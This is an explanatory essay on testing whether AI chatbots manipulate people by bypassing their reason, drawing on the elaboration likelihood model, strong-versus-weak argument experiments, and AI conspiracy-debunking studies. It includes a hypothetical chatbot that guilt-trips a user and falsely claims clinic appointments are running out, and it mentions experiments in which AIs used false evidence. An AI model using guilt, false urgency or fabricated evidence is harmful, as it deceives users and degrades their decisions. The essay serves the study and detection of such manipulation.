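# Bypassing Rational Agency as a Test for Manipulation by AI

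## What does it mean for an influence to bypass someone's reason?

Manipulation is a morally suspect kind of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. One long-standing proposal is that a manipulator changes someone's mind by bypassing their capacity to weigh reasons, which a legitimate persuader would engage. The proposal has become more important in practice as chatbots built on large language models have spread, because they can change what people believe. Anthropic relies on it in the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, which describes manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". A rule against manipulation defined this way is useful only if someone can check whether a system follows it.

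Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the shingles vaccine for her seventy-year-old father. Beforehand, she rates her agreement with the statement "The vaccine would do my father more good than harm" at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, the chatbot gives her trial results for people his age, describes the usual side effects, and lists the conditions under which a doctor would advise waiting. In another, it tells her that a caring daughter would have arranged this long ago, and falsely claims that the clinic's last appointments will be gone after tonight. In both versions, she rates her agreement at 60 afterward.

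Her two ratings are identical in both versions, so they don't show whether evidence or guilt persuaded her. Reading the transcripts would help here, since the claim about the appointments is false and anyone could check it, but it will not always help. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent exchange. Sound evidence may also persuade a reader who has noticed only that it looks scientific. Measurement therefore has to cover the listener as well as the text.

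### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the widest term, and covers anything that changes what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates coercion, which works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat to someone's bodily safety, from persuasion, which people can at least in theory resist. Persuasion in this sense includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion means changing someone's belief by giving evidence or arguments that they can assess. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore exclude arguments in a language or technical vocabulary that the audience cannot follow, and regard them as manipulation in the guise of rational persuasion.

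Deception means inducing false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, as do the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen in their 2024 review of research on persuasion by language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. The remark about the last appointments is deception, but the remark about caring daughters can make the woman feel guilty without giving her any false belief.

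None of these borders is sharp. Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line separates rational from manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client about their body in the same session. Some influence also fits none of the categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which is hardly an argument and isn't coercion, but seems odd to call manipulation.

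El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish between harm in the process of persuasion and harm in its outcome. Rational persuasion can end badly, as when good arguments convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal containing an ingredient that nobody knows the child is allergic to. Manipulation can also have a good outcome, since the father may be better off vaccinated. On this view, the guilt conversation still wrongs the daughter because it interferes with how she makes up her mind. Detecting that wrong requires looking at the process rather than the father's later health.

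### The bypassing account and its rivals

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence on someone's choice manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their powers of reflection. He deliberately leaves the word "sufficiently" open. Subliminal advertising clearly qualifies, a road sign about deer clearly does not, and a vivid presentation of a particular mortgage's advantages falls somewhere between them. In one of his cases, which resembles the daughter's, a father urges his adult son to visit by recalling the years he spent raising him and wondering aloud how long he has left to live.

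Klenk also attributes the account to T. M. Wilkinson, who wrote in 2013 about manipulation and nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option). Sunstein has since changed his wording. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. But he still holds the older idea, and later in the interview he objects that manipulators bypass what people know about their own good.

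El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They take a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between *reason-bypassing* influence, which operates beyond a person's awareness and evaluation, and *reason-countering* influence, which stirs up emotions or desires that the person is conscious of, even against her considered judgement. The daughter is aware of her guilt, so by this distinction the chatbot countered her reason. Klenk, however, counts an AI's guilt trip on behalf of a charity as bypassing, because it targets the emotions and skips deliberation. Anthropic's constitution permits appeals to emotion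 when they are accurate and relevant, so by its standard an emotional appeal is not enough to show that an influence bypasses reason.

The account has several rivals. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In 1996, Robert Noggle described it as a kind of trickery, trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. He later broadened this to inducing mistakes, which also covers pressuring people into acting against their better judgement. Klenk defines manipulation by indifference, meaning that the manipulator chooses a method because it works, regardless of whether it reveals any reasons to the target.

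Each of these definitions requires different evidence. To test for hidden influence, one could ask listeners what they had noticed. Versions of the trickery account that depend on the influencer's intentions are hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have none, and Klenk proposes indifference partly to avoid that difficulty. Evidence of indifference would come from how a developer built and trained the system. Bypassing concerns how a message changes a belief, which experiments on listeners can study. As a definition of manipulation, bypassing faces counterexamples, including peer pressure and ordinary trust in testimony, but a measure of it could be informative even if manipulation turned out to be something broader.

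### Three readings of "bypass"

Before anyone can measure bypassing, they have to decide what the word means, and the literature supports at least three readings.

On the *deliberation* reading, an influence bypasses reason if it changes a belief without any conscious deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be the model case, if it worked as people commonly imagine. Klenk adopts this reading for simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, taken strictly, it implies that guilt trips, nagging and most other everyday tactics would not count as manipulation. A daughter whose father guilt-trips her may well lie awake deliberating about whether she has neglected him. The reading is also hard to test. An investigator would have to show both that deliberation took place and that it affected the belief, since people can rehearse arguments for a view that they reached in another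 way.

Sunstein also suggests an *opportunity* reading when he writes that manipulated people can justly complain that they have not had "a fair chance to make a decision on their own". The false deadline fits this reading well, because it takes away the day on which the daughter might have called her father's doctor. Opportunity is fairly easy to observe, since one can count the minutes or check whether the listener was able to ask questions. But it describes only the listener's circumstances, and a listener with plenty of time may never use it. A lack of time does not show manipulation either. A passenger who shouts that the car is about to crash gives the driver no chance to reflect, and Sunstein uses this case as an example of innocent influence.

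The driver's reaction is still sensitive to what he hears. He brakes because the passenger shouted about a crash, and he would not have braked at a shout about a pretty church. On the *sensitivity* reading, an influence bypasses reason if the resulting belief does not depend on the merits of the reasons offered. Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". He adds that this failure need not bypass rationality, so he evidently uses the word "bypass" more narrowly. Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo have defended related views, in which the manipulator makes the target respond worse to reasons.

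The encyclopedia objects that there are many kinds of reasons (moral, prudential, objective, subjective), and that defenders of this family of views must say which ones count. This is a serious difficulty for actions, but less so for factual beliefs, where the relevant reasons are those that bear on whether the claim is true. For example, the daughter's guilt might be a reason to ring her father more often, but it isn't evidence that the vaccine would do him good.

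The sensitivity reading can be put as a counterfactual question: had the reasons been worse, would the belief have moved less? Let Δ(strong) stand for the change in a listener's rating after a conversation that offers strong reasons, and Δ(weak) for the change after a conversation that is the same in every other respect but offers weak ones. A simple measure of *reason-responsiveness* is then

reason-responsiveness = Δ(strong) − Δ(weak).

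If the daughter would move 20 points on strong evidence and 5 on weak evidence, 15 of the 20 points depended on the quality of the evidence. If she would move 20 points in both cases, none of her movement depended on it. Results in between are possible, which fits Sunstein's view that manipulation comes in degrees. A version of the test works even when the conversation contains no evidence. The investigator leaves the guilt in place, adds good evidence to one copy of the conversation and poor evidence to another, and checks whether the addition changes how far she moves.

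This reading is the easiest of the three to test because the investigator needs only control over the message and a rating of the belief. Nobody has to observe the listener's thoughts or agree on how much time is fair. The reading also fits a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which Robin McKenna adapts in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on persuasive AI. Under that definition, the persuader must supply reasons for an attitude, and the listener must adopt it because she recognises some of those reasons. A chatbot that gives excellent evidence to someone who is moved only by its confident tone meets the first requirement but not the second.

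### The basic persuasion experiment

Experimenters can't observe both Δ(strong) and Δ(weak) in one person, because a person can hear an argument for the first time only once, so they compare groups instead. In the standard design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to a group. The treatment group talks with the AI about the statement, while the control group talks with it about something unrelated or has no conversation. Then everyone rates the statement again.

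The control group is needed because ratings can change without any persuasion, for instance when people reconsider a hasty first answer. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any difference between them larger than chance would explain must come from the conversation.

In an invented example, the treatment group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 40 to 42. The effect of the conversation is (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points, which researchers usually call percentage points on such a scale. Another sample of people would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual changes, the standard error is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.26. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96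 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 7.5 to 12.5 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average effect.

A narrow interval shows that the researchers have measured the size of the effect precisely, but it doesn't show how the influence worked. Suppose two chatbots each produce the 10 points above with strong arguments, but when the experimenters substitute weak ones, one chatbot's effect drops to 2 points and the other's stays at 10. The original experiment, which used only strong arguments, would have given the same result for both. An average can also conceal a mixture, since 10 points might mean that evidence moved half the participants by 20 points and the rest not at all, or that evidence moved half by 10 and flattery moved the other half by 10. A large effect doesn't indicate manipulation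 either, because a conclusive proof should move people a long way and a clumsy guilt trip may not move them at all.

Published experiments also leave open whether messages persuade people through their reason. McKenna describes a 2023 study in which Hui Bai and colleagues at Stanford had people read political messages on subjects such as carbon taxes and a ban on assault weapons. Some were written by humans and some by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive. Readers, who did not know which was which, found the AI's messages more evidence-based and well-reasoned, and the human ones richer in stories and vivid imagery. These descriptions of the messages don't establish that the AI persuaded through reasons and the humans through something else, because an appearance of careful reasoning can sway someone who never examines the reasoning.

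Comparing one effect with another does not solve the problem if the experimenters vary something other than the quality of the reasons. In debates that Francesco Salvi and colleagues ran in 2024, also described by McKenna, the later model GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents. When the researchers gave it basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was significantly more persuasive than the humans. That gain could reflect rational persuasion or manipulation, because tailoring of either kind would raise the average. El-Sayed and colleagues count offering someone with a history of burnout the arguments for taking a break as rational persuasion, and frightening a person whom the system has identified as anxious as manipulation.

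## How can strong and weak arguments show whether people are weighing reasons?

Social psychologists have estimated the difference Δ(strong) − Δ(weak) with human speakers since about 1980, though to explain persuasion in general rather than to detect manipulation. They give one group strong arguments for a conclusion and another group weak arguments for the same conclusion. If the strong arguments change people's views much more than the weak ones do, the researchers take this as a sign that people were thinking about the arguments.

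### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced conflicting results. An expert source, for example, made a message more persuasive in some experiments, had no effect in others, and occasionally made it less persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explained the inconsistency by differences in how much people think about a message. They call careful thinking about a message's content *elaboration*, and treat it as a continuum from ignoring the arguments to examining all of them. In one of their examples, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and works out his own taxes under the new system, while another supports the reform because he trusts the Secretary.

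Petty and Cacioppo say that the man in the library has taken the *central route* to persuasion and the trusting man has taken the *peripheral route*. The routes are the two ends of the continuum, and most people fall somewhere between them, depending on their motivation and ability. People think harder about a topic that affects them personally, and some people enjoy thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Distraction and a lack of background knowledge make elaboration harder. Even a motivated person who can't follow the arguments may have to rely on the speaker's reputation.

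The model predicts that as elaboration increases, the quality of the arguments matters more, and cues such as the speaker's expertise matter less. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, stresses that this is a claim about relative influence, so a careless listener may still respond to good arguments a little. Researchers also use the prediction in reverse, taking more favourable attitudes after strong arguments than after weak ones as evidence that people made an effort to consider the arguments (Handley and Runnion, 2011).

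That inference needs care, because Petty and Cacioppo also allow for biased elaboration. Someone may think hard about a message only to defend the view she started with, and better arguments will then hardly move her. The gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments therefore measures the amount of thinking only indirectly. It more directly measures how much a belief depends on the quality of the arguments, which is what matters for a test of bypassing.

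### The comprehensive-exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the prediction on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They told the students that the new chancellor wanted recommendations for policy changes, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Each student then listened to one recording over headphones. In every recording, the same man read arguments for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

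The researchers varied three things independently. They told half the students that the changes would take effect the following year, when the students themselves might have to sit the exam, and the other half that the changes were ten years away. They attributed the recording either to a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities, and one weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic position.

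Arguments that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest went into the strong recording, and those that had prompted mostly counterarguments went into the weak one. The pretest also showed that the two versions were equally easy to follow. Both recordings contained eight arguments. This was an improvement on an earlier experiment by Shelly Chaiken, who had compared messages containing two arguments and six, because a listener can side with the longer message without thinking about any of its arguments.

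After listening, the students rated the exam on several scales, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single score on which one point is roughly one standard deviation. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18. The other groups' averages were as follows.

| What the students heard | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, expert source | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
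| Exam next year, high-school source | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| Exam in ten years, expert source | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Exam in ten years, high-school source | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, the strong arguments were more persuasive than the weak ones by about 1.1 on average, while the expert source added only about 0.1. Among students who would have left long before it began, the gap between strong and weak arguments was about 0.3, and the expert source added about 0.7.

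Some of the gap came from people rejecting weak arguments. When the exam was a year away, strong arguments left students about 0.8 more favourable than those who had heard no arguments, and weak arguments left them about 0.3 less favourable. The drop was too small to be statistically reliable, but people who become less favourable after hearing a bad case are responding to the quality of the reasons.

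Strong arguments probably didn't persuade students mainly by making the speaker seem competent, although students who heard them did rate the speaker as better qualified (7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 among those who heard weak ones). The label naming the source also made the speaker seem more competent, though the difference was smaller (6.8 against 5.7), yet it barely changed the attitudes of students who might face the exam.

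### What an interaction is

Statisticians say that two variables *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the exam experiment, the effect of argument quality depended on whether the exam would affect the listener. The size of an interaction is a difference between differences:

interaction = (gap when the exam is near) − (gap when the exam is far off) ≈ 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.

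The interaction would have been zero if the two gaps had been equal, even if strong arguments had done better in both groups. Petty and colleagues calculated that if there were really no interaction, chance would produce one at least this large less than 2% of the time.

The interaction helps to rule out other explanations of the gap. If the strong recording had simply contained more agreeable phrases that lifted every listener's mood, it should have benefited about equally in both groups. Since the gap was much smaller when the exam was remote, a better explanation is that students thought harder about the arguments when the outcome affected them. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality had more effect on people who had a reason to care about the product, while those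 who did not were more affected by whether the endorser was a sports star or an ordinary citizen.

### Two hypothetical AIs

Suppose researchers test two chatbots on the same claim. AI A moves listeners 12 points with strong arguments and 3 points with weak ones. AI B moves them 12 points with strong arguments and 10 with weak ones. The gap between strong and weak arguments is 9 points for AI A and 2 points for AI B.

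With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 11.5 for A's gap and from about −0.5 to 4.5 for B's, so B's gap could be zero. The difference between the gaps is 7 points, with a wider interval of about 3.5 to 10.5 because it combines the uncertainty of four groups.

For AI A, 9 of the 12 points depended on which arguments it used. This is evidence that its listeners were responding to something in the arguments, but it doesn't show that A wasn't manipulating them. The other 3 points could have come from guilt or flattery, and the 9 points could reflect how the arguments were presented. In the exam experiment, the strong recording relied on statistics and the weak one on quotations and anecdotes, so the strong one would have been more persuasive to a listener who was impressed by any number, even if that listener never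 judged the arguments. To rule this out, researchers can put numbers in the weak version too, with a flaw that listeners will notice only if they think about them.

AI B's small gap might mean that its listeners were moved by something other than reasons, but it might also have a harmless cause, such as a *ceiling effect*. If B's listeners started at 88 on the 100-point scale, strong arguments could have raised their ratings by at most 12 points. Researchers can check for this by looking at starting ratings, or avoid it by recruiting people who begin lower on the scale.

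The weak arguments may also have been fairly good. If B's strong version cited a large medical trial and its weak version cited a smaller but competent one, a sensible listener would have shifted their view after hearing either. The size of a gap depends on how much the two versions differ in strength, so comparing A's 9 with B's 2 is fair only if both chatbots used equally strong arguments in one condition and equally weak arguments in the other.

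Or B's listeners may not have cared about the topic. The same exam recordings produced a gap of 1.1 in one group of students and 0.3 in another, but that doesn't mean the recordings manipulated only the second group. To separate the chatbot's influence from the listeners' indifference, researchers need a baseline, such as the same arguments printed on a plain page and shown to similar people. If the plain page produces a gap of 8 points and B a gap of 2, B's presentation has made people less sensitive to the quality of the arguments. If the plain page also produces a gap of 2, the topic or the arguments are more likely to be responsible.

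Presentation can have this kind of effect. Petty and colleagues describe another of their experiments from 1981, in which rhetorical questions led people to think more about a message that didn't concern them, but disrupted the thinking of people it did concern.

### What makes an argument strong?

Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it carefully. O'Keefe objects that this defines strength by an argument's effects rather than by an independent standard of quality. The researchers selected arguments that appealed to careful thinkers, then found that these arguments persuaded careful thinkers. In an earlier book, O'Keefe compared this finding to announcing that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". He added that if strong arguments failed to persuade careful thinkers, researchers could conclude that the arguments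 had not been strong.

The objection does not make the whole exam experiment circular, because the pretest did not guarantee that the gap would shrink when the exam was ten years away. But the problem is serious for a test of bypassing, which is meant to show whether a belief depends on the merits of the reasons. The test cannot show this if "merit" just means persuasiveness. A persuasive fallacy might count as a strong argument in the pretest, and listeners who fell for it would seem to be weighing reasons.

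Persuasiveness also depends on the audience. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) showed people arguments about subjects such as the death penalty and gun control. Conscientious people were more persuaded by emotional exchanges taken from online debates, and agreeable people by factual ones. A pretest could therefore rank the same arguments differently depending on who took part.

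Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The Role of Argument Quality in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, found another problem with the materials. An argument for a policy usually claims that the policy will have some effect, which can be more or less likely and more or less desirable. (Areni and Lutz call the likelihood "argument strength", a narrower sense than usual.) When their participants rated the original exam arguments, the strong and weak sets differed in desirability but not in likelihood. One weak argument, for instance, cited an undesirable effect, that the exam would make students more anxious. This matters for factual beliefs because the desirability of an effect is no evidence that it will happen. Someone who supports the exam because it is supposed to raise starting salaries may never have considered whether it would.

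O'Keefe's remedy is to judge arguments by standards that don't depend on who finds them persuasive. He thinks this doesn't require a complete theory of good argument, since people can often agree that one argument is better than another without agreeing on why. He also thinks the strong exam arguments really are better than the weak ones, for example because their evidence is more relevant.

*A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) tested that impression. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, sorted 18 of the exam arguments by type and answered a set of critical questions about each. One strong argument reported that average grades at Duke University had risen by 31% since it introduced the exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. For this argument, the questions included whether anything else could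 explain the rise. About 90% of the judges' answers counted in favour of the strong arguments and 3% against them. For the weak arguments, the figures were 71% and 25%.

By this standard the weak arguments were worse in both likelihood and desirability. Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently failed to notice the flaws in likelihood. But even the weak arguments did well on most of the critical questions, so "weak" in this research means only weaker than the strong arguments. A chatbot that moves people 3 points with arguments like these has not necessarily done anything wrong.

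The same paper reports an experiment that kept the claimed benefits the same and changed only how well the evidence supported them. Sixty Dutch students read about a new oral exam that would supposedly begin either at their own university the next year or at another university in about ten years. The strong text said that average grades had risen by 34% where the exam already existed. The weak text gave the same figure but mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials during the same period. The strong text also cited a government ministry to support the claim that teaching had improved, while the weak text cited only a teacher, who had an obvious interest in saying so.

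The quality of the evidence made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even when they might have to take the exam. With only 15 students in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the gap among students facing the exam would extend about 0.7 standard deviations either side. But the small sample is a less convincing explanation for why only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned any of the flaws. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, also varied likelihood and desirability separately, and found that texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive.

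A gap of zero can therefore come from people who read attentively but didn't spot the flaw. O'Keefe suggests that careful thinkers probably notice some kinds of flaw and miss others, and notes that people tend to give a single example more weight than it deserves. Before testing a chatbot, researchers could ask people similar to the listeners to look for the flaws in the weak version. If most of them find the flaws when asked, but the chatbot's weak version still changes listeners' views as much as the strong one, lack of skill becomes a less plausible explanation.

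### How well the findings replicate

Carpenter combined 134 experimental results on the model in a 2015 meta-analysis and, according to Simply Psychology's online overview *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Critics still argue about whether there are two separate routes to persuasion, and a rival theory, the unimodel, describes a single process that handles both easy and hard information. The strong-versus-weak test works either way, since it measures only whether beliefs respond to the quality of arguments. But combining many studies doesn't solve the circularity problem if those studies also chose their arguments by how people reacted to them.

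Large replications have produced more mixed results. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found a larger gap between ratings of strong and weak arguments among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, a collaborative replication project, tested this on 2,365 people. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* reports that participants found the stronger arguments more compelling, and that argument quality accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in their ratings. But the gap was not reliably larger among people with a high need for cognition.

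Petty and Cacioppo responded that the replication had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and reported that a revised procedure produced the original pattern, while the Many Labs 3 procedure did not. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then repeated that study with 1,219 people in nine locations. They found the interaction between argument quality and need for cognition with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated. Ebersole's team could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, but they still recommend it, with large samples.

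The finding that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones has therefore held up better than the finding that the size of this gap differs between kinds of people. This is a practical problem for tests of AI, because comparing two chatbots also means comparing two gaps, and a study large enough to detect each gap may be too small to show that they differ. The exam experiment had only about 18 students in each of its eight groups, so its interaction of 0.8 is a poor guide to how large an effect to expect.

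### When an AI writes the arguments

All the students in a given group of the exam experiment heard the same recording. But a chatbot composes each reply to what the participant has just written, so researchers have no finished text to pretest. They have to instruct the chatbot to give strong or weak arguments and then check whether it did.

In the example of the daughter who asks about the shingles vaccine, researchers could tell one copy of the chatbot to argue from large clinical trials and another to argue from individual patients' stories, with both keeping the same tone and length. The second copy might still mention a trial when she asks how it knows the vaccine works. It might also sound less confident because it has so little evidence, so a delivery cue would change along with the reasons. Giving each copy a fixed list of facts and forbidding it to use any others would reduce these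 problems but make the conversation less natural. Some experiments go further and remove an AI's evidence altogether, or have it use false evidence.

To check whether the chatbot followed its instructions, graders who don't know what those instructions were can read the transcripts and rate the strength of the arguments, along with features such as length and apparent confidence. If the arguments meant to be weak score nearly as high as the strong ones, a gap of 2 points is very little evidence about whether the listeners weighed reasons.

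However, the grades should not replace random assignment. A sceptical listener may ask harder questions and so draw better arguments out of either copy. If the researchers sorted conversations by grade, the high-scoring group might contain more sceptics, and the researchers could not tell whether a difference in belief came from the arguments or the people.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) changed the listener instead. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing information about the proposals. In one experiment the target was a program that changed its choice only if the new information made another proposal better according to its assigned values. When o3 had to find out for itself what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance.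 But when people played the program's role, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have persuaded people with rhetoric, which would not have worked on the program. But human listeners are more cooperative than the program, which never volunteered information. If they told o3 what they cared about, it could have chosen the relevant facts and persuaded them rationally. Deciding between these explanations would require varying the quality of o3's arguments, whereas Moore and colleagues varied what o3 knew about its listener.

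### Can language models grade arguments?

Grading thousands of conversations would take people a long time, so researchers could use another language model instead. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this works. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four earlier studies of political reasoning. In two of those studies, people had rated the strength of arguments for and against policies on subjects such as oil drilling and tax cuts. For each experimental condition, Pate and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the opposing arguments from that of the supporting ones, then compared the models' results with the human ones.

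The models' ratings matched people's poorly. The two correlated moderately in one study but only weakly in the other, where none of the correlations was statistically significant. The models agreed with people about which side had the stronger arguments in at most half of the conditions.

Most of the ten were small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and several are now old, so larger current models may do better. More fundamentally, the human ratings were not a standard of good judgement. In one of the original studies, people who had read that the parties were polarised on an issue rated the arguments for their own party's position as stronger. A model that disagreed with them might have been the better judge. Pate and colleagues asked whether models reason as people do, but a grader of argument strength needs to recognise good support for a conclusion.

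A more direct test would use texts with known flaws. Researchers could check whether a model points out that the university had replaced its lectures with tutorials, which almost none of the Dutch students mentioned. They could also give the model the critical questions that the two judges used and compare its answers with theirs. Pate and colleagues mention earlier research showing that language models tend to favor their own output, so the grader should ideally come from a different developer than the chatbot being tested.

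## What happens when an AI persuades without evidence, or with false evidence?

Because arguments are hard to grade, some researchers have instead told an AI to persuade people without evidence. If it persuades them just as well as it does with evidence, the evidence can't have been what changed their minds. Researchers have also let an AI make up evidence to test whether people respond more to true claims than to false ones. Most of these experiments concern conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence.

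### Removing the evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people who believed conspiracy theories became considerably less confident in them after a chatbot argued with them about their own reasons. This challenges the common view that people hold such beliefs because they satisfy psychological needs, so facts should hardly affect them. But the chatbot was also polite, attentive and fluent, and any of these qualities, rather than the facts, might have persuaded them.

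*Just the facts* (2025) tested which part mattered by running eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4, with 1,297 participants in all. Costello (2025) explained in a thread that each version removed one possible explanation for the effect. In one, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI's goal was to change their minds, which should have weakened the effect if it depended on concealing that goal. In another, they told participants that their job was to beat the AI in a debate. In a third, the AI supplied accurate information and made no other attempt to persuade, and in a fourth, it wrote much shorter messages.

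Belief in the conspiracy theories fell in every version except the one in which the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. In the terms used earlier, Δ(evidence) − Δ(no evidence) was about as large as the whole effect, as one would expect if people were responding to the evidence.

The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 162 people. With a standard deviation of 20 points in individual changes, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 4.4 points on either side of the estimate. Politeness and fluency could therefore have contributed a few points, but are very unlikely to have contributed the 12 or more that debunking conversations have produced in other experiments.

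The AI without evidence may also have differed from the others in ways other than its lack of evidence. A participant who asks for proof and receives only reassurance might conclude that no proof exists and become less willing to listen. But that would still be a response to the quality of the reasons, so it doesn't count against the main interpretation.

*Just the facts* also includes a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case GPT-4's persuasive tactics, which varied between versions. Only reasoning-based tactics significantly mediated belief change. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, while Costello reports that the unpersuaded mentioned distrust of AI, bias or inadequate evidence. The conversations also had more effect on people who scored higher on actively open-minded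 thinking.

The mediation result is weaker evidence than the null result. The researchers chose which instructions GPT-4 received, but they couldn't randomly assign the tactics it used within a conversation. An open-minded participant might ask more questions about the evidence, prompting GPT-4 to give more reasoning, and also be more willing to change their mind, even if the extra reasoning had no effect. The label "reasoning-based" also describes only what GPT-4 wrote, so participants may have been persuaded by the appearance of reasoning.

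A separate experiment supports the claim that facts matter. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Others read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counterarguments. A control group talked with the AI about working from home.

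The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation and by 9.26 points more than the bare statement, so the statement alone reduced belief by about 4 points. That is roughly the effect of an authority's disapproval without reasons, although some participants may have reasonably taken the statement as a sign that experts had examined the theory. The comparison is less exact than the one in *Just the facts*, because a short statement differs from a conversation in length and attention as well as in evidence. Rabb and colleagues note that the 13.1-point reduction is close to the reductions of 16.8 and 12.3 points in the two original debunking experiments.

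### Persuasion without counterevidence can still give reasons

In other settings, AI systems have changed beliefs with very few facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, collecting their data within days, when hardly anyone knew what had happened. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI still reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who either discussed something irrelevant or read a fact sheet.

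According to Costello's summary, the AI relied on encouraging caution and critical thinking because it had few facts to cite. Two days after a shooting, "nobody has enough information yet to conclude that" is a good reason to be less confident, though it would be a poor reply to someone who has read about the Kennedy assassination for thirty years. The finding therefore may not conflict with the null result in *Just the facts*, despite appearances.

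Questions can have a similar effect. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that believers were less convinced of their theories after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in those theories. A person who notices a gap in her own case has a reason to doubt it, even though the chatbot supplied no information. Removing counterevidence from an experiment therefore doesn't necessarily remove reasons, so an AI that persuades without facts may not have bypassed anyone's judgement.

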